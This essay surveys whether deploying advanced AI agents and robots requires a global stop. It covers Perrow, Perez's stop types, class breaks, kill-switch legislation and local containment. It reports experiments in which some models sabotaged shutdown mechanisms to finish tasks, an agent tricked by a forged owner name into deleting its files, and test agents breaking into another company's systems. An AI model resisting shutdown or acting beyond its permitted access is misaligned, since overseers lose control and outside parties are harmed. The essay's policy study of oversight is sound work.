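# Deploying Advanced AI and Robots Without a Global Stop: How Fast Flaws Spread and What Can Halt Them

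## What a global stop would be, and what it would have to stop

A global stop is a way to halt every running copy of an AI system, or of a whole class of systems, wherever the copies run and whoever runs them. The idea has drawn attention because companies now run the same software in many places at once, so an error in that software is present in every copy. Thousands of businesses may use the same AI agent, which is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. Similarly, an operator may install the same update in one night across a fleet, which is all the robots or vehicles it runs on the same software.

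If such an error came to light in a widely used agent, several parties could each stop part of the agent's activity. The company behind the model could cut off access to the copies on its own computers. A business that uses the agent could cancel the passwords and digital keys that let the agent into the firm's e-mail or bank account. A cloud provider could shut down the machines it rents out, and the owner of a household robot could take out the battery. *The Law of Stop* (Oren Perez, 2026), a study of how law has provided for stopping dangerous machinery, finds that none of these parties can stop all of the activity, and that no public or private body has the authority to do so.

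The partial stops do work, and Perez explains why. A model asked to send an e-mail produces only a request, which an ordinary program with access to the mail account carries out. Whoever controls that program can block the action regardless of what the model produces. A global stop is difficult because there are many such programs, with many owners.

### Three senses of "global stop"

People use the phrase for three different things, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

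In an operator-wide stop, one operator halts everything it runs. Anthropic did this with two of its most capable models in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not finish restoring them until July 1. It could carry out the order alone because it controlled access to both models. Anthropic objected that other companies' public models offered comparable capability, and an operator-wide stop does not reach those models.

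A class-wide stop halts one kind of system across all its operators. Aviation regulators did this in 2019 when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. For AI, it might cover every agent built on a particular model, including those running on hardware the model's developer does not own. Whoever ordered the stop would need power over all the operators and would need to know who they were.

A global stop would halt all advanced AI everywhere. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories took a step towards this by calling for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement concerns how fast laboratories build new systems but, as Perez points out, does not address how to stop a system that is already running.

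### The tools of stopping

A kill switch is a control that lets an operator or an authority halt a running system, like the red button on a treadmill. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would give the government this kind of power over individual AI systems. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

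A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or limits activity when a measured quantity crosses a set level. For example, a bank could block an agent's payments once their hourly total passes a fixed sum. Response time, the interval from the start of a failure until someone or something halts it, includes noticing the failure, deciding what to do and acting. A circuit breaker shortens it by removing the human decision, but it reacts only to the quantity its designers chose to measure.

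Other tools limit how many machines a fault can reach. In a staged rollout, an operator releases a change to a small share of machines and widens the share only if nothing goes wrong. A phone maker might send a new software version to one phone in a hundred, called the canary group, and wait a few days. If the batteries start draining too fast, the maker can do a rollback, which returns machines to the last version known to work.

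Halting a machine is of little use if it remains dangerous. A safe state is a condition in which a halted system does no further harm and can be left that way. A lift is in a safe state when it is standing at a floor with its doors open, but not when it is stuck between floors with a sick passenger inside. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez complains that such requirements rarely specify what counts as one.

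A shared flaw is a defect present in every copy of a program, model or component, so that all the copies can fail in the same way. If a school textbook misprints a date, for example, every class that uses the book learns the same wrong date. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) identifies this problem in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many applications. Reusing these models saves money because they are expensive to train, but it also makes the applications' weaknesses more alike. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise warn that failures may become correlated where essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. Both arguments are based on the structure of the technology, not on measurements of how often copies fail together.

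### Perrow's two conditions

A shared flaw determines how many copies can go wrong, but not whether anyone can step in before the damage spreads. On that second question, the debate draws on older research on industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will suffer serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He held that this happens only when a technology has both "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling".

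Perrow's leading case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A *Book Review* of his work, written for a university course, describes the sequence. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and triggered a false signal. Emergency pumps started but pushed against valves that maintenance staff had closed two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened and jammed. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators had good reason to think it was shut, and it leaked coolant for 140 minutes. All the failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds. *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article by Perrow, adds that the operators could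 easily have handled any one of them on its own.

Interactive complexity means that two or more failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw, and that the people on the spot cannot understand for some critical period. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part reaches the others with little time or slack to intervene. Perrow gave it four marks:

- The process cannot wait.
- Its steps come in a fixed order.
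- There is only one method of reaching the goal.
- Supplies, equipment and staff have little to spare.

One condition can occur without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, since nobody can isolate a breach once it starts, but engineers can easily understand what has happened. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled because the dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or take back a bad decision. Accidents become "normal" only where both conditions hold, and by "normal" Perrow meant inescapable, not frequent.

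A shared flaw in an AI system does not necessarily produce a normal accident. Perrow distinguished normal accidents from the far more common kind in which a component fails and the consequences follow an expected path, and he thought the second kind preventable. A thousand copies of a faulty agent that never exchange messages are rather like a thousand dams built from one bad drawing. Copies that act on one another's output carry a different risk. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes "strong coupling", in which agents rely on other agents even when those agents' actions have harmful effects, so errors grow as they pass along.

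Perrow also argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, while complex systems need local control, because only the people close to a small failure can make sense of it. He saw no clear way to have both without massive and inefficient redesign. A global stop is the most extreme form of central control, so his argument about tight coupling supports it, but his argument about complexity weighs against it.

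Perrow recommended that society abandon, sharply scale back or redesign any system that has both properties and could kill hundreds of people at once. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy, which does add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also decouple a system's parts. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers split the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow also cited air traffic control as a system whose coupling had loosened over time, so both sides agree that decoupling works.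 But Perrow expected it to greatly reduce efficiency, while Dulac and colleagues think that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals.

### Perez's four types of stop

Perrow asked why systems run out of control. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, September 2026, revised October 2026) examines what it takes to halt them, and sorts stops into four types by what can be halted, who may halt it and what makes halting it hard.

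The escalator is the simplest case. One button stops one machine, anyone present may press it, and doing so is generally safe. But people may not use it. Early on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Needless stops are also a risk, because they can throw riders off their feet.

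Operators in a process plant, such as a refinery, must halt a running reaction in a set order. Cutting the power can release heat and pressure that the process normally contains. US federal law therefore reserves emergency shutdown for "qualified operators". After a refinery fire in 2012, California guaranteed every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, but left the order to the operator in charge of the unit. Automatic systems also bring a plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold, which makes them circuit breakers in the sense given above. However, these systems can be attacked. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the safety controllers.

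On a railway network, stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so the driver, the signaller and the central controller share the authority to stop trains and have to coordinate. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. Passengers can raise an alarm, but on modern carriages between stations it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform. This is sensible, but at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

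AI agents combine these difficulties. An agent can be halted through its login credentials, its permission to use particular tools, or the chips it runs on. Stopping it at one of these points may leave the activity running at another, and instructions already sent will still take effect. The developer, the business using the agent and the infrastructure provider each control only a part. Perez argues that a capable agent can also act against the stop itself, which has no counterpart in the older cases. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, covering thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. However, the researchers had set up a conflict between the task and the shutdown, and in a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless situations the rate of resistance was about 16%. Perez accepts that the experiments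 show the behaviour is possible but do not show that it is common.

Agents can also stop too easily. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command for agents therefore has to be hard to forge as well as hard to evade, and a forged command would do more damage the more copies it reached.

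People take three positions on these problems. Supporters of a global stop think nobody should deploy advanced AI agents or robots widely until there is a way to halt every copy. Supporters of local stops think gradual release, automatic limits and a working stop for each operator are enough to contain a flaw. Opponents of a global switch think the switch would itself be dangerous, because anyone who misused it, stole it or set it off by mistake could halt everything at once.

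## The case that deployment needs a global stop

Supporters of a global stop seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Put together from several writers, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A flaw in a widely used system is present in every copy, and the copies act on it at machine speed.
2. People notice a failure, decide what to do and act more slowly than that.
3. Stopping the copies in one place leaves the others running.
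4. Once people depend on the system, or its effects have spread, there is no earlier state to go back to.
5. So nobody should deploy a system of this kind without a way to stop all of it.

Suppose ten thousand firms use the same AI agent to pay their bills, and an update makes it treat every payment reminder as a new bill, so the firms start paying twice. The next morning an accountant at one firm notices and switches off its agent, but the others keep running. By the time the developer hears of the problem, some suppliers have spent the money, and many of the firms no longer employ anyone who can pay bills by hand.

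### A flaw in every copy

The argument starts from what the computer security specialist Bruce Schneier calls a class break, a vulnerability that defeats a whole class of systems instead of a single one (Schneier, 2016, *Class Breaks*). A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, even if the lock there has the same design. But a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may let an attacker make one card that opens every room. If the attacker publishes the software, anyone can make the card, and if the locks are online, someone could open all of them at once, remotely.

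Schneier illustrates the change with two kinds of insurance risk. Burglaries and house fires strike a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, whereas a flood strikes everyone or no one. He made the same point about cars in an interview with SecureWorld, saying that they "don't break all at once", so repair shops can handle a steady stream of them.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether faults are independent or shared. Suppose ten thousand delivery robots each break down once in ten thousand days on average. If their faults are independent, the repair shop gets about one robot a day. If they share a fault, the shop may get none for 27 years and then ten thousand in one morning. Schneier's warning that driverless cars will be "much safer than people-driven cars, until suddenly they're not" describes this second pattern.

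A class break in his sense involves an attacker, who looks for the flaw and exploits it repeatedly until someone fixes it. A flaw can also do damage without an attacker, as with the paying agents. But the copies may then fail at different times, depending on when each one meets the conditions that trigger the flaw. They fail simultaneously only if something triggers it in all of them at once, such as an attacker, a shared update or an event that reaches every copy.

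### Machines faster than the people in charge of them

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), argued that people may react too slowly to control their machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that people can always step in and redirect a machine because they made it. He granted that people could perhaps understand any machine they build sooner or later, but the machine may finish its task before their criticism can matter. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before the car can stop.

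Wiener's main example was a checkers program that learned from the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener thought the designers of such machines lacked a working understanding of many of the steps behind the machines' decisions.

A switch does not solve this problem by itself, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the people in charge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who cannot stand because he cannot feel what position they are in. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Even a slow machine can cause this problem if people learn too late what it is doing. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before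 he learned that he should have halted it six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a famous checkers program of this kind, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that its output contains only what someone put in, "barring of course, an infrequent case of malfunctioning". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from rules the programmer gave it. Two decades later, in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

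Samuel may well have been right that machines have no will, but the argument for a global stop does not depend on their having one. The paying agents are carrying out a mistaken rule in ten thousand places. Samuel's exception for "infrequent" malfunctions is what matters here, and their infrequency is less reassuring when the same malfunction occurs in every copy.

His reply is a stronger objection to the proposed remedy. If a machine's bad behaviour comes from its instructions, better instructions should prevent it. Wiener partly agreed, writing that anyone who uses a machine that acts too fast to interfere with had better be quite sure it has the right purpose. People can therefore stay safe either by keeping the ability to interfere or by being certain that the purpose is right.

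Someone who wants to make a stop compulsory therefore has to show that certainty is unattainable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) claim that it is, at least for now. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They think the field understands little or nothing about how its systems work and has no reliable way to steer them.

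### Stopping one part of a larger activity

When different people control different parts of a system, the person who can stop a part may have no reason to. Schneier's 2017 essay *Click Here to Kill Everyone* describes such a case. In October 2016, an attacker took over digital video recorders, webcams and routers and used them to flood Dyn, a company that provided a critical service to many large websites. Sites including Twitter, Reddit and Netflix went offline. The owners of the recorders could have unplugged them, but the devices still worked and the owners did not know any of the victims. The attacker also released the code, and within a week people had built a dozen attack tools from it.

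Schneier argued that people were building a "world-size robot" without realising it. The internet now has sensors that collect information, computers that decide what to do, and devices such as furnaces, locks and cars that act. Together these fit the classic definition of a robot, although this one has no single body or goal and no central brain. He concluded that any solution must work everywhere and for every kind of device.

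Schneier proposed remedies other than a global stop, although his argument seems to support one. He wanted a new government agency for computer technology, and he wanted people to connect fewer things. He also favoured devices that keep some basic function when offline, and less centralised systems in general. A supporter of a global stop accepts that the parts form a whole and looks for a way to halt it, while Schneier would rather reduce the harm that a failure in one part can do to the others.

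In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI worries about delays when a developer notices a serious problem in a rival company's system. Finding the right people there and persuading them to shut it down could take hours, days or longer.

How much keeps running after a local stop depends on how the system's parts are connected. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Halting one copy ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on that copy, or if someone can interrupt them too. They think a distributed system can still be controlled, because its designers can build in boundaries between the parts and agree on shutdown procedures in advance. The premise about local stops is therefore true of only some systems. The accountant could stop only one agent, but the developer can stop all ten thousand if it runs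 them on its own computers.

### No earlier state to return to

A rollback would restore the agent's software but not the money. Sienicki and Sienicki write that once other people or systems have acted on harmful outputs, stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier damage in place. Delay can also make a failure harder to repair. If the failure disrupts communications, for example, the crews who would restore them can no longer coordinate, and the failure lasts longer.

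Dependence can also make a system hard to stop. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop it, but no workable way to do without it. The firms in the example can switch off their agents at any time, but then their bills go unpaid. Sienicki and Sienicki think organisations can avoid this loss of control by keeping independent fallback systems, retaining people with the old skills and practising the changeover.

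Both points help explain why supporters want the stop to exist before deployment. Early on, a developer can add and test a stop while few people rely on the system. After several years, even a test would interrupt something important. But a halt also does more harm as more people depend on the system, and a halt that covers every copy does the most.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The four premises describe how a failure would unfold, but not how bad it would be. Double payments are a nuisance, and few people would forbid the paying agent because of them. The conclusion also needs the premise that the possible harm is great enough to justify giving up the system's benefits until a stop exists.

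Schneier invokes the precautionary principle, under which people should err on the side of not deploying a technology without proof that it is secure when the potential harm is great enough. He expected the principle to become more important once an attacker could open every door lock or hack every power plant. But the principle requires proof of security, and a stop is only one way to limit the damage when security fails. Schneier wanted designers to assume that class breaks are possible and to build systems that stay secure anyway.

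The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act think the potential harm has grown because AI has moved "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", as Congressman Ted Lieu said in a statement his office released with the bill. His examples were financial transactions, transport systems and cyber operations. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, said AI should keep advancing but stewardship means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build".

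In a television interview that August, Rep. Ted Lieu compared the bill to crash testing for cars (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He said developers could build their models as they liked, but they or the government would need to be able to shut down a finished model that turned out to have a flaw or pose a catastrophic risk.

Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation backs the bill, came closest to saying that deployment needs a global stop when he said that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, made a commercial case. He said that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that developers who can shut down their agents will release them sooner and win more customers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said that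 the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The comparison is a good argument for building in a way to shut a system down before deploying it, but a global stop would have to halt every deployed system rather than just one.

Barnett and Scher want the world to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI work on demand. This would make it possible to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems until researchers have good reason to think that progress can resume safely. They accept that there may be no consensus in favour of a Halt. But they argue that it should be uncontroversial for humanity to be able to stop if it ever decides to, so work on an Off Switch should start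 now.

They also argue that people who doubt AI will escape human control have reason to want the option of a global stop, because the same ability to monitor AI projects and enforce limits on them would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. This argument supports having the option, which is a weaker claim than that nobody should deploy anything until it exists. They list slower benefits from AI and difficulty of implementation among the option's drawbacks, and rate the risk of locking in a harmful regime or set of values as medium.

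Even where the potential harm is great, a stop is useful only if it would work. Sienicki and Sienicki identify three assumptions behind the common reply that people can simply switch a dangerous computer off:

- Someone identifies the danger in time.
- Someone can trace it to components that people are able to reach.
- Interrupting it does not create a greater hazard.

They think these conditions can hold, especially for systems with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures. A global stop has to meet them too, and it makes only one of them easier, because whoever holds it can halt every copy without working out which are faulty. But it makes the third condition harder to meet, because it also halts the healthy copies and every service that relies on them.

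A global stop doesn't help with the first condition either, because if people are too slow to notice a failure, the person in charge of the stop will be too. A circuit breaker could act sooner, but only in response to the quantity it measures.

A global stop can still save time after somebody notices a flaw. Suppose each faulty copy does harm at a steady rate *r* per hour, and operator *i* runs *nᵢ* copies and takes *Tᵢ* hours to stop them. With local stops alone, the total harm is *r* × (*n₁T₁* + *n₂T₂* + …). With a single stop that halts all *N* copies after *T* hours, it is *r* × *N* × *T*. The single stop therefore reduces harm only if *T* is shorter than the average local time, weighted by the number of copies each operator runs.

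In the example, one accountant noticed the fault overnight, while thousands of others had not. If her warning could halt every agent, *T* would be far below the average and the single stop would work much better. But whoever controls the stop will want to check her warning before cutting off ten thousand firms, and checking adds to *T*. The calculation also leaves out the harm done by the stop itself. If the faulty copies trigger one another, however, the harm they do accelerates, so each hour saved prevents more of it.

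### How much has to stop

The argument concludes that there must be a way to stop "all of it", and what that includes depends on who runs the copies and what they have in common. If the developer runs every paying agent on its own computers, an operator-wide stop can halt them all. If the system could do grave harm, the premises directly support requiring an operator-wide stop, which needs no authority over other companies.

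The AI Kill Switch Act works at this level. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that each developer would carry out the order on its own system, and that the Act would not create a universal switch under government control. The Act also does not make a switch a condition of release. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the duty covers only systems that earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year, and such systems would already be in wide use.

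The argument justifies a class-wide stop only if dangerous copies are running where the developer cannot halt them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines, make this possible. Lieu has said that the bill as written does not cover them, and called them "a difficult problem" because people can change whatever they want once they have the model. Supporters of a class-wide stop would also have to show that the flaw survives in the altered copies. If half the users have already removed it, a class-wide stop would halt their systems unnecessarily.

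ControlAI describes a regulator who learns of an imminent emergency and has no way to "pull the plug" on several companies at once. This scenario shows what an authority over all the operators would do, but not why systems from several companies would become dangerous together. That would require the companies to share a model or component, or their systems to act on one another's output.

A worldwide stop is justified only if the danger comes from advanced AI in general. A fault in one company's payment agent doesn't justify switching off another company's translation service. Barnett and Scher see a general danger because they expect AI to far surpass people in every strategically important activity, and they regard losing control of it as the default outcome if developers build it soon. On that view, stopping one company or one country would leave the danger in place. But this is a forecast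 about systems that nobody has built yet, and it does not follow from the four premises, which are about copies of existing systems.

ControlAI's version of the stop would select systems by the computing power used to train them. If a head of government found that a system was catastrophically dangerous, they would tell other leaders, and each would shut down any system trained with a similar amount of computing power. This assumes that such systems share the danger, even if different companies built them in different ways. ControlAI proposes rehearsing the procedure by shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not comply.

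The case for a moratorium relies little on Wiener's argument about speed. Barnett and Scher are describing a halt that governments would agree on and that could last for decades. Such a halt may come soon enough to prevent companies from building the next generation of systems. But to stop a flaw that thousands of copies are already acting on, governments would need to have decided in advance who gives the order and on what evidence, and every operator would need to be able to carry it out at once.

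## The case for local stops and the case against a global one

Many critics of a global stop think it is both unnecessary and dangerous, but these are separate objections. Someone could think local stops are inadequate and still believe a global stop would be more dangerous than relying on local ones alone.

### Networks that grew without a master switch

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks whose operators agree to carry one another's traffic. Nobody can turn all of it off, but an operator who sees an attack coming from a neighbouring network can block that network. When a line on a power grid develops a fault, automatic breakers disconnect it in a fraction of a second and the current takes other routes. Air traffic controllers each handle one sector of the sky. All three systems rely on partition, which means they are divided so that trouble in one part cannot easily spread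 to the next. They also keep spare capacity, and their operators usually introduce new equipment gradually while the old keeps running.

These systems do fail. On power grids, blackouts have spread across whole regions as one overloaded line after another disconnected. Engineers responded with better protection and stricter operating rules, but they did not build one switch to shut down the whole grid.

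The railway rules that Perez studied show how local stops can protect a network without halting all of it. On the Metropolitan Railway, drivers and gatekeepers as well as guards carried the explosive charges, so that anyone likely to be near an obstruction could warn an approaching train. A driver who set one off had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to assume there was danger. Train crews later clipped a short wire across both rails, which made the signalling system register a train on that stretch and turned the signals behind it to danger.

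Partition also helps before anyone has noticed a fault, because it reduces the number of copies the fault can reach. In the earlier calculation, harm depended on how many copies each operator ran and how long it took to stop them. If the ten thousand firms had installed the faulty payment update in ten weekly batches, an accountant at a firm in the first batch could have found the error while nine thousand firms still had the old version.

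Supporters of a global stop reply that dividing a system into separate parts keeps trouble from spreading between them, but doesn't help when every part already has the same flaw. Dividing the sky into sectors keeps aircraft apart, but it did not protect against a design flaw in every Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators had to ground the whole type after two crashes.

The grounding is also a precedent for local stops, because no single authority ordered it. Perez recounts that China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, the European regulator followed on March 12, and the United States acted on March 13. The American order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Within three days, separate authorities had stopped nearly the whole class of aircraft. That may be quick enough for a fault that appears on one flight in many thousands, but faulty payment agents could do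 most of their damage in an afternoon.

### Stopping the agents within reach

Several people in the security industry recommend local control of AI agents. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security advises firms to control the agents they run and keep outside agents out. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert suggests dividing agents into small groups and giving each workload its own identity, so that a firm can revoke each workload's access separately. An executive at the data company ThoughtSpot, writing in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, points out that a large organisation may run thousands of models and agents. Shutting them all down because one misbehaves would do more damage than the incident.

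The SC Media commentary *A ‘kill switch’ law only makes sense for a worst-case scenario* adds that a kill switch comes too late, because the model has already acted by the time anyone uses it. It recommends cutting off an agent's access automatically as soon as its behaviour departs from policy, which is a form of circuit breaker. Security vendors gain when firms follow such advice, but Perez, a law professor, also wants stops to rely on controls outside the agent, such as its credentials and connections.

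The best evidence for local stops comes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when about seven hundred of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It did not need to halt every copy of the agents.

However, that stop protected only one target. OpenAI needed another four days to trace the attack to its own agents, and until then no outsider could have known which company to ask to stop them. Hugging Face also had a capable security team. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, reported in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks is a software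 company with a commercial interest in the result.

Perez's own data show a similar pattern. He had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harms involving AI. After he excluded cases where AI was incidental, 1,213 remained, and no stop had occurred in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. The database collects harms, so it probably misses many faults that someone stopped in time. At most, the two sets of figures suggest that good local stops are rare today. They do not show whether such stops would be enough if firms had them.

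Stopping one company's model may also fail to stop the agents that use it. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent combines a model with a "harness", the small program that gives the model memory and directs its work. If OpenAI cuts off the harness, the harness can switch to a model from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company. Supporters of a global stop can cite this as a reason to reach beyond one company, but Nguyen thinks the only guaranteed stop would be to shut down the whole internet, which few supporters would want.

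### Perez's proposal

Perez has the most detailed plan for making distributed stops work. He identifies six sites at which someone could halt an agent, each with its own weakness:

| Site | Who usually controls it | Limits of a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| Connections to tools and services | Business using the agent | The agent's program may retry or find another route |
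| The server running that program | The business or its cloud provider | Someone can restart the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Developer | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover acquiring chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | A power cut may corrupt the logs and cannot undo effects elsewhere |

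The law would require whoever controls each site to keep a working stop there and to use it when ordered. Before deployment, everyone needed to carry out a stop would have to agree to a binding joint plan for doing so. Each command would have to carry proof of who sent it and of their authority to send it. The checks would run separately from the agent, so that the agent could neither decide whether a valid command applied to it nor disable the stop mechanism.

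Perez would also let a public agency order infrastructure companies to interrupt a specified activity to avert serious, imminent harm. These companies supply computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools, and no AI law he surveyed is addressed to them. The order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users and set the conditions for resuming the activity. It would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could seek prompt review.

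An agency also needs evidence, but the developer, which usually knows most about a system, has a financial interest in keeping it running. Perez would let businesses that use high-risk systems see the developer's test records. These businesses would report serious incidents to the developer and the regulator at the same time, whereas under EU law they tell the developer first. If a business provided credible evidence, the regulator would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have an enforceable right to inspect models and contest the developer's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have made only voluntary promises to admit independent evaluators.

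The rest of the plan assumes that some stops will fail:

- Physical equipment under an agent's control, such as an oven, would have a manual stop that anyone present could use without a password.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without AI, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies.
- Some actions would become final only after a delay. A one-day hold on transfers, for instance, would have let the accountant cancel her firm's duplicate payments.
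- Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records, and individuals could store their medical and financial records where no agent could reach them.

In this plan, Perez partly agrees with both sides. He rejects the single switch, but he wants working stops in place before deployment and a public body that can order several companies to act. He also recognises the trade-off that Perrow described. One authority over all six sites would have to reach each of them, decide the order of the interventions and check that each one had worked. Dividing the power among agencies would make coordination even harder.

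Supporters of a global stop could accept most of the plan and still object that an agency can't enforce its orders outside its own country. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that stopping rogue AI in one country will not stop it globally. Perez shares some of this worry. The effort to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, relied on voluntary help from antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

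### The switch as a target

Opponents of a global switch can use the supporters' first premise to argue against it. If every copy of a system obeys the same stop mechanism, every copy shares any flaw in that mechanism. An attacker who learned to forge the stop command could halt every copy, but would have to defeat separate stops one by one. Attackers have already targeted shutdown equipment with the Triton malware.

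In 2010 the United States considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies. It abandoned the effort partly over fears that the switch would threaten speech and create a single point of failure, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, published in July 2026. Researchers who proposed AI chips that work only while a regulator keeps renewing their licence raised a similar concern. They warned of risks, including that a badly implemented switch could become a target for criminals, according to a 2024 post on Slashdot. Blocking the renewals for long enough would also stop the chips, so an attacker might not need to forge a command.

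The usual remedy is to require several people or institutions to approve a halt, so that stealing one key is not enough to trigger it. But each extra approval takes time, and speed was the main reason for wanting a single stop. Another option is for each developer to carry out the order on its own systems, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require. This avoids a shared mechanism, although developers would still have to verify that the order was genuine.

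### The switch as a power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a government-mandated kill switch would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He is especially concerned about information and communications systems, where a shutdown could raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment.

Both sides cite the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Opponents can point out that officials used this power without disclosing a specific national-security finding. Lieu replies that the government should set procedures before an emergency. He says the episode proves the need for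 his bill, because Washington had to improvise with a trade rule that had no defined thresholds or graduated options.

Lieu is right that the power exists whether or not Congress passes a law. A statute could limit that power by setting thresholds and allowing appeals. It could also make shutdowns more common, because officials would no longer have to stretch a trade rule to order one.

A worldwide halt would require much more power than this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want governments to stop AI research everywhere. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile account of their views, says they would ban anyone from holding more than eight advanced chips without oversight and have an international coalition destroy rogue data centres, by airstrikes if necessary. Their colleague Malo Bourgon described a more limited aim in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary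 committee, published by openparliament.ca. Like Barnett and Scher, he wants the world to have the option of stopping. Even that option requires governments to monitor AI projects before any emergency, and they could misuse that monitoring too.

### The switch as a source of outages

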